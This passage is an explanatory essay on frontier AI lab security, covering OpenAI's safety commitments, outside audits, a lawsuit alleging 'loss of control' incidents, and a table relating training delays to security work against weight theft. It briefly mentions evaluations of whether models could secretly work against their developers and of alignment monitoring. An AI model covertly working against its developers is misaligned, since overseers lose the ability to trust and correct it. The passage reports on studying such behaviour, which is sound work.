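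OpenAI has made several commitments since the summer that would help it notice and repair failures. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers security risks and how the company detects, investigates and externally reports critical safety incidents.

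OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said this would support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. ITPro doesn't mention a test of whether a foreign spy could steal the weights, which would need different expertise.

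California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that the company puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet. If he is right about the company's priorities, then once public attention moves on, OpenAI may drop protections that slow research.

### Slowing down to gain time

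If security repairs will take longer than developing the next dangerous model, a lab can delay the model. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that a lab that hasn't prepared will have to either go ahead and let China steal superintelligence, or wait for a security programme to finish and risk losing its lead.

The size of the delay is easy to calculate:

delay needed = time to finish the repair − time until the dangerous model at full speed

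It makes no difference whether the lab stops for a short time or works more slowly for longer. The table uses Dean's estimate of 12 months for the repair. It assumes that the lab starts six and a half months ahead of its main foreign rival, roughly the current gap between the best American and Chinese models, and that the rival continues at its old pace.

| Time until the dangerous model at full speed | Delay needed | Lead left afterwards |
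|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | none (2.5 months behind) |
| 6 months | 6 months | 0.5 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | none | 6.5 months |

A lab can therefore wait without losing its lead only if it starts the security work early enough. If it begins the whole programme when the dangerous model is three months away, it will lose its lead. If it has already done half the work by then, it needs a delay of only three months and keeps a lead of three and a half months. These figures support AI Lab Watch's proposal to prepare for SL5 early.

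Real delays have been short by comparison. OpenAI paused training twice, once for two weeks and once for 11 days. Anthropic's two announced delays add up to at least ten weeks, close to what a lab would need if the dangerous model were nine months away. But Amodei didn't present the second delay as a response to theft, and Anthropic hasn't said that either delay would bring it to SL5.

A lab that slows down alone also loses ground to its American competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed common rules that would require a company to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models passed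 a set level of ability. Amodei had proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development a few hours earlier.

OpenAI suggests measuring a model's ability partly by perplexity, a score of how well it predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that labs can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The company did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Without a measure that outsiders can check, each lab would have to trust its competitors to slow down too.

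Common rules would help American labs wait for one another, but a foreign thief wouldn't have to follow them. Waiting also does more harm after a theft, because the thief can use the stolen model in the meantime. During a three-month pause, a thief who worked 1.5 times as fast with the model would make four and a half months of progress instead of three.
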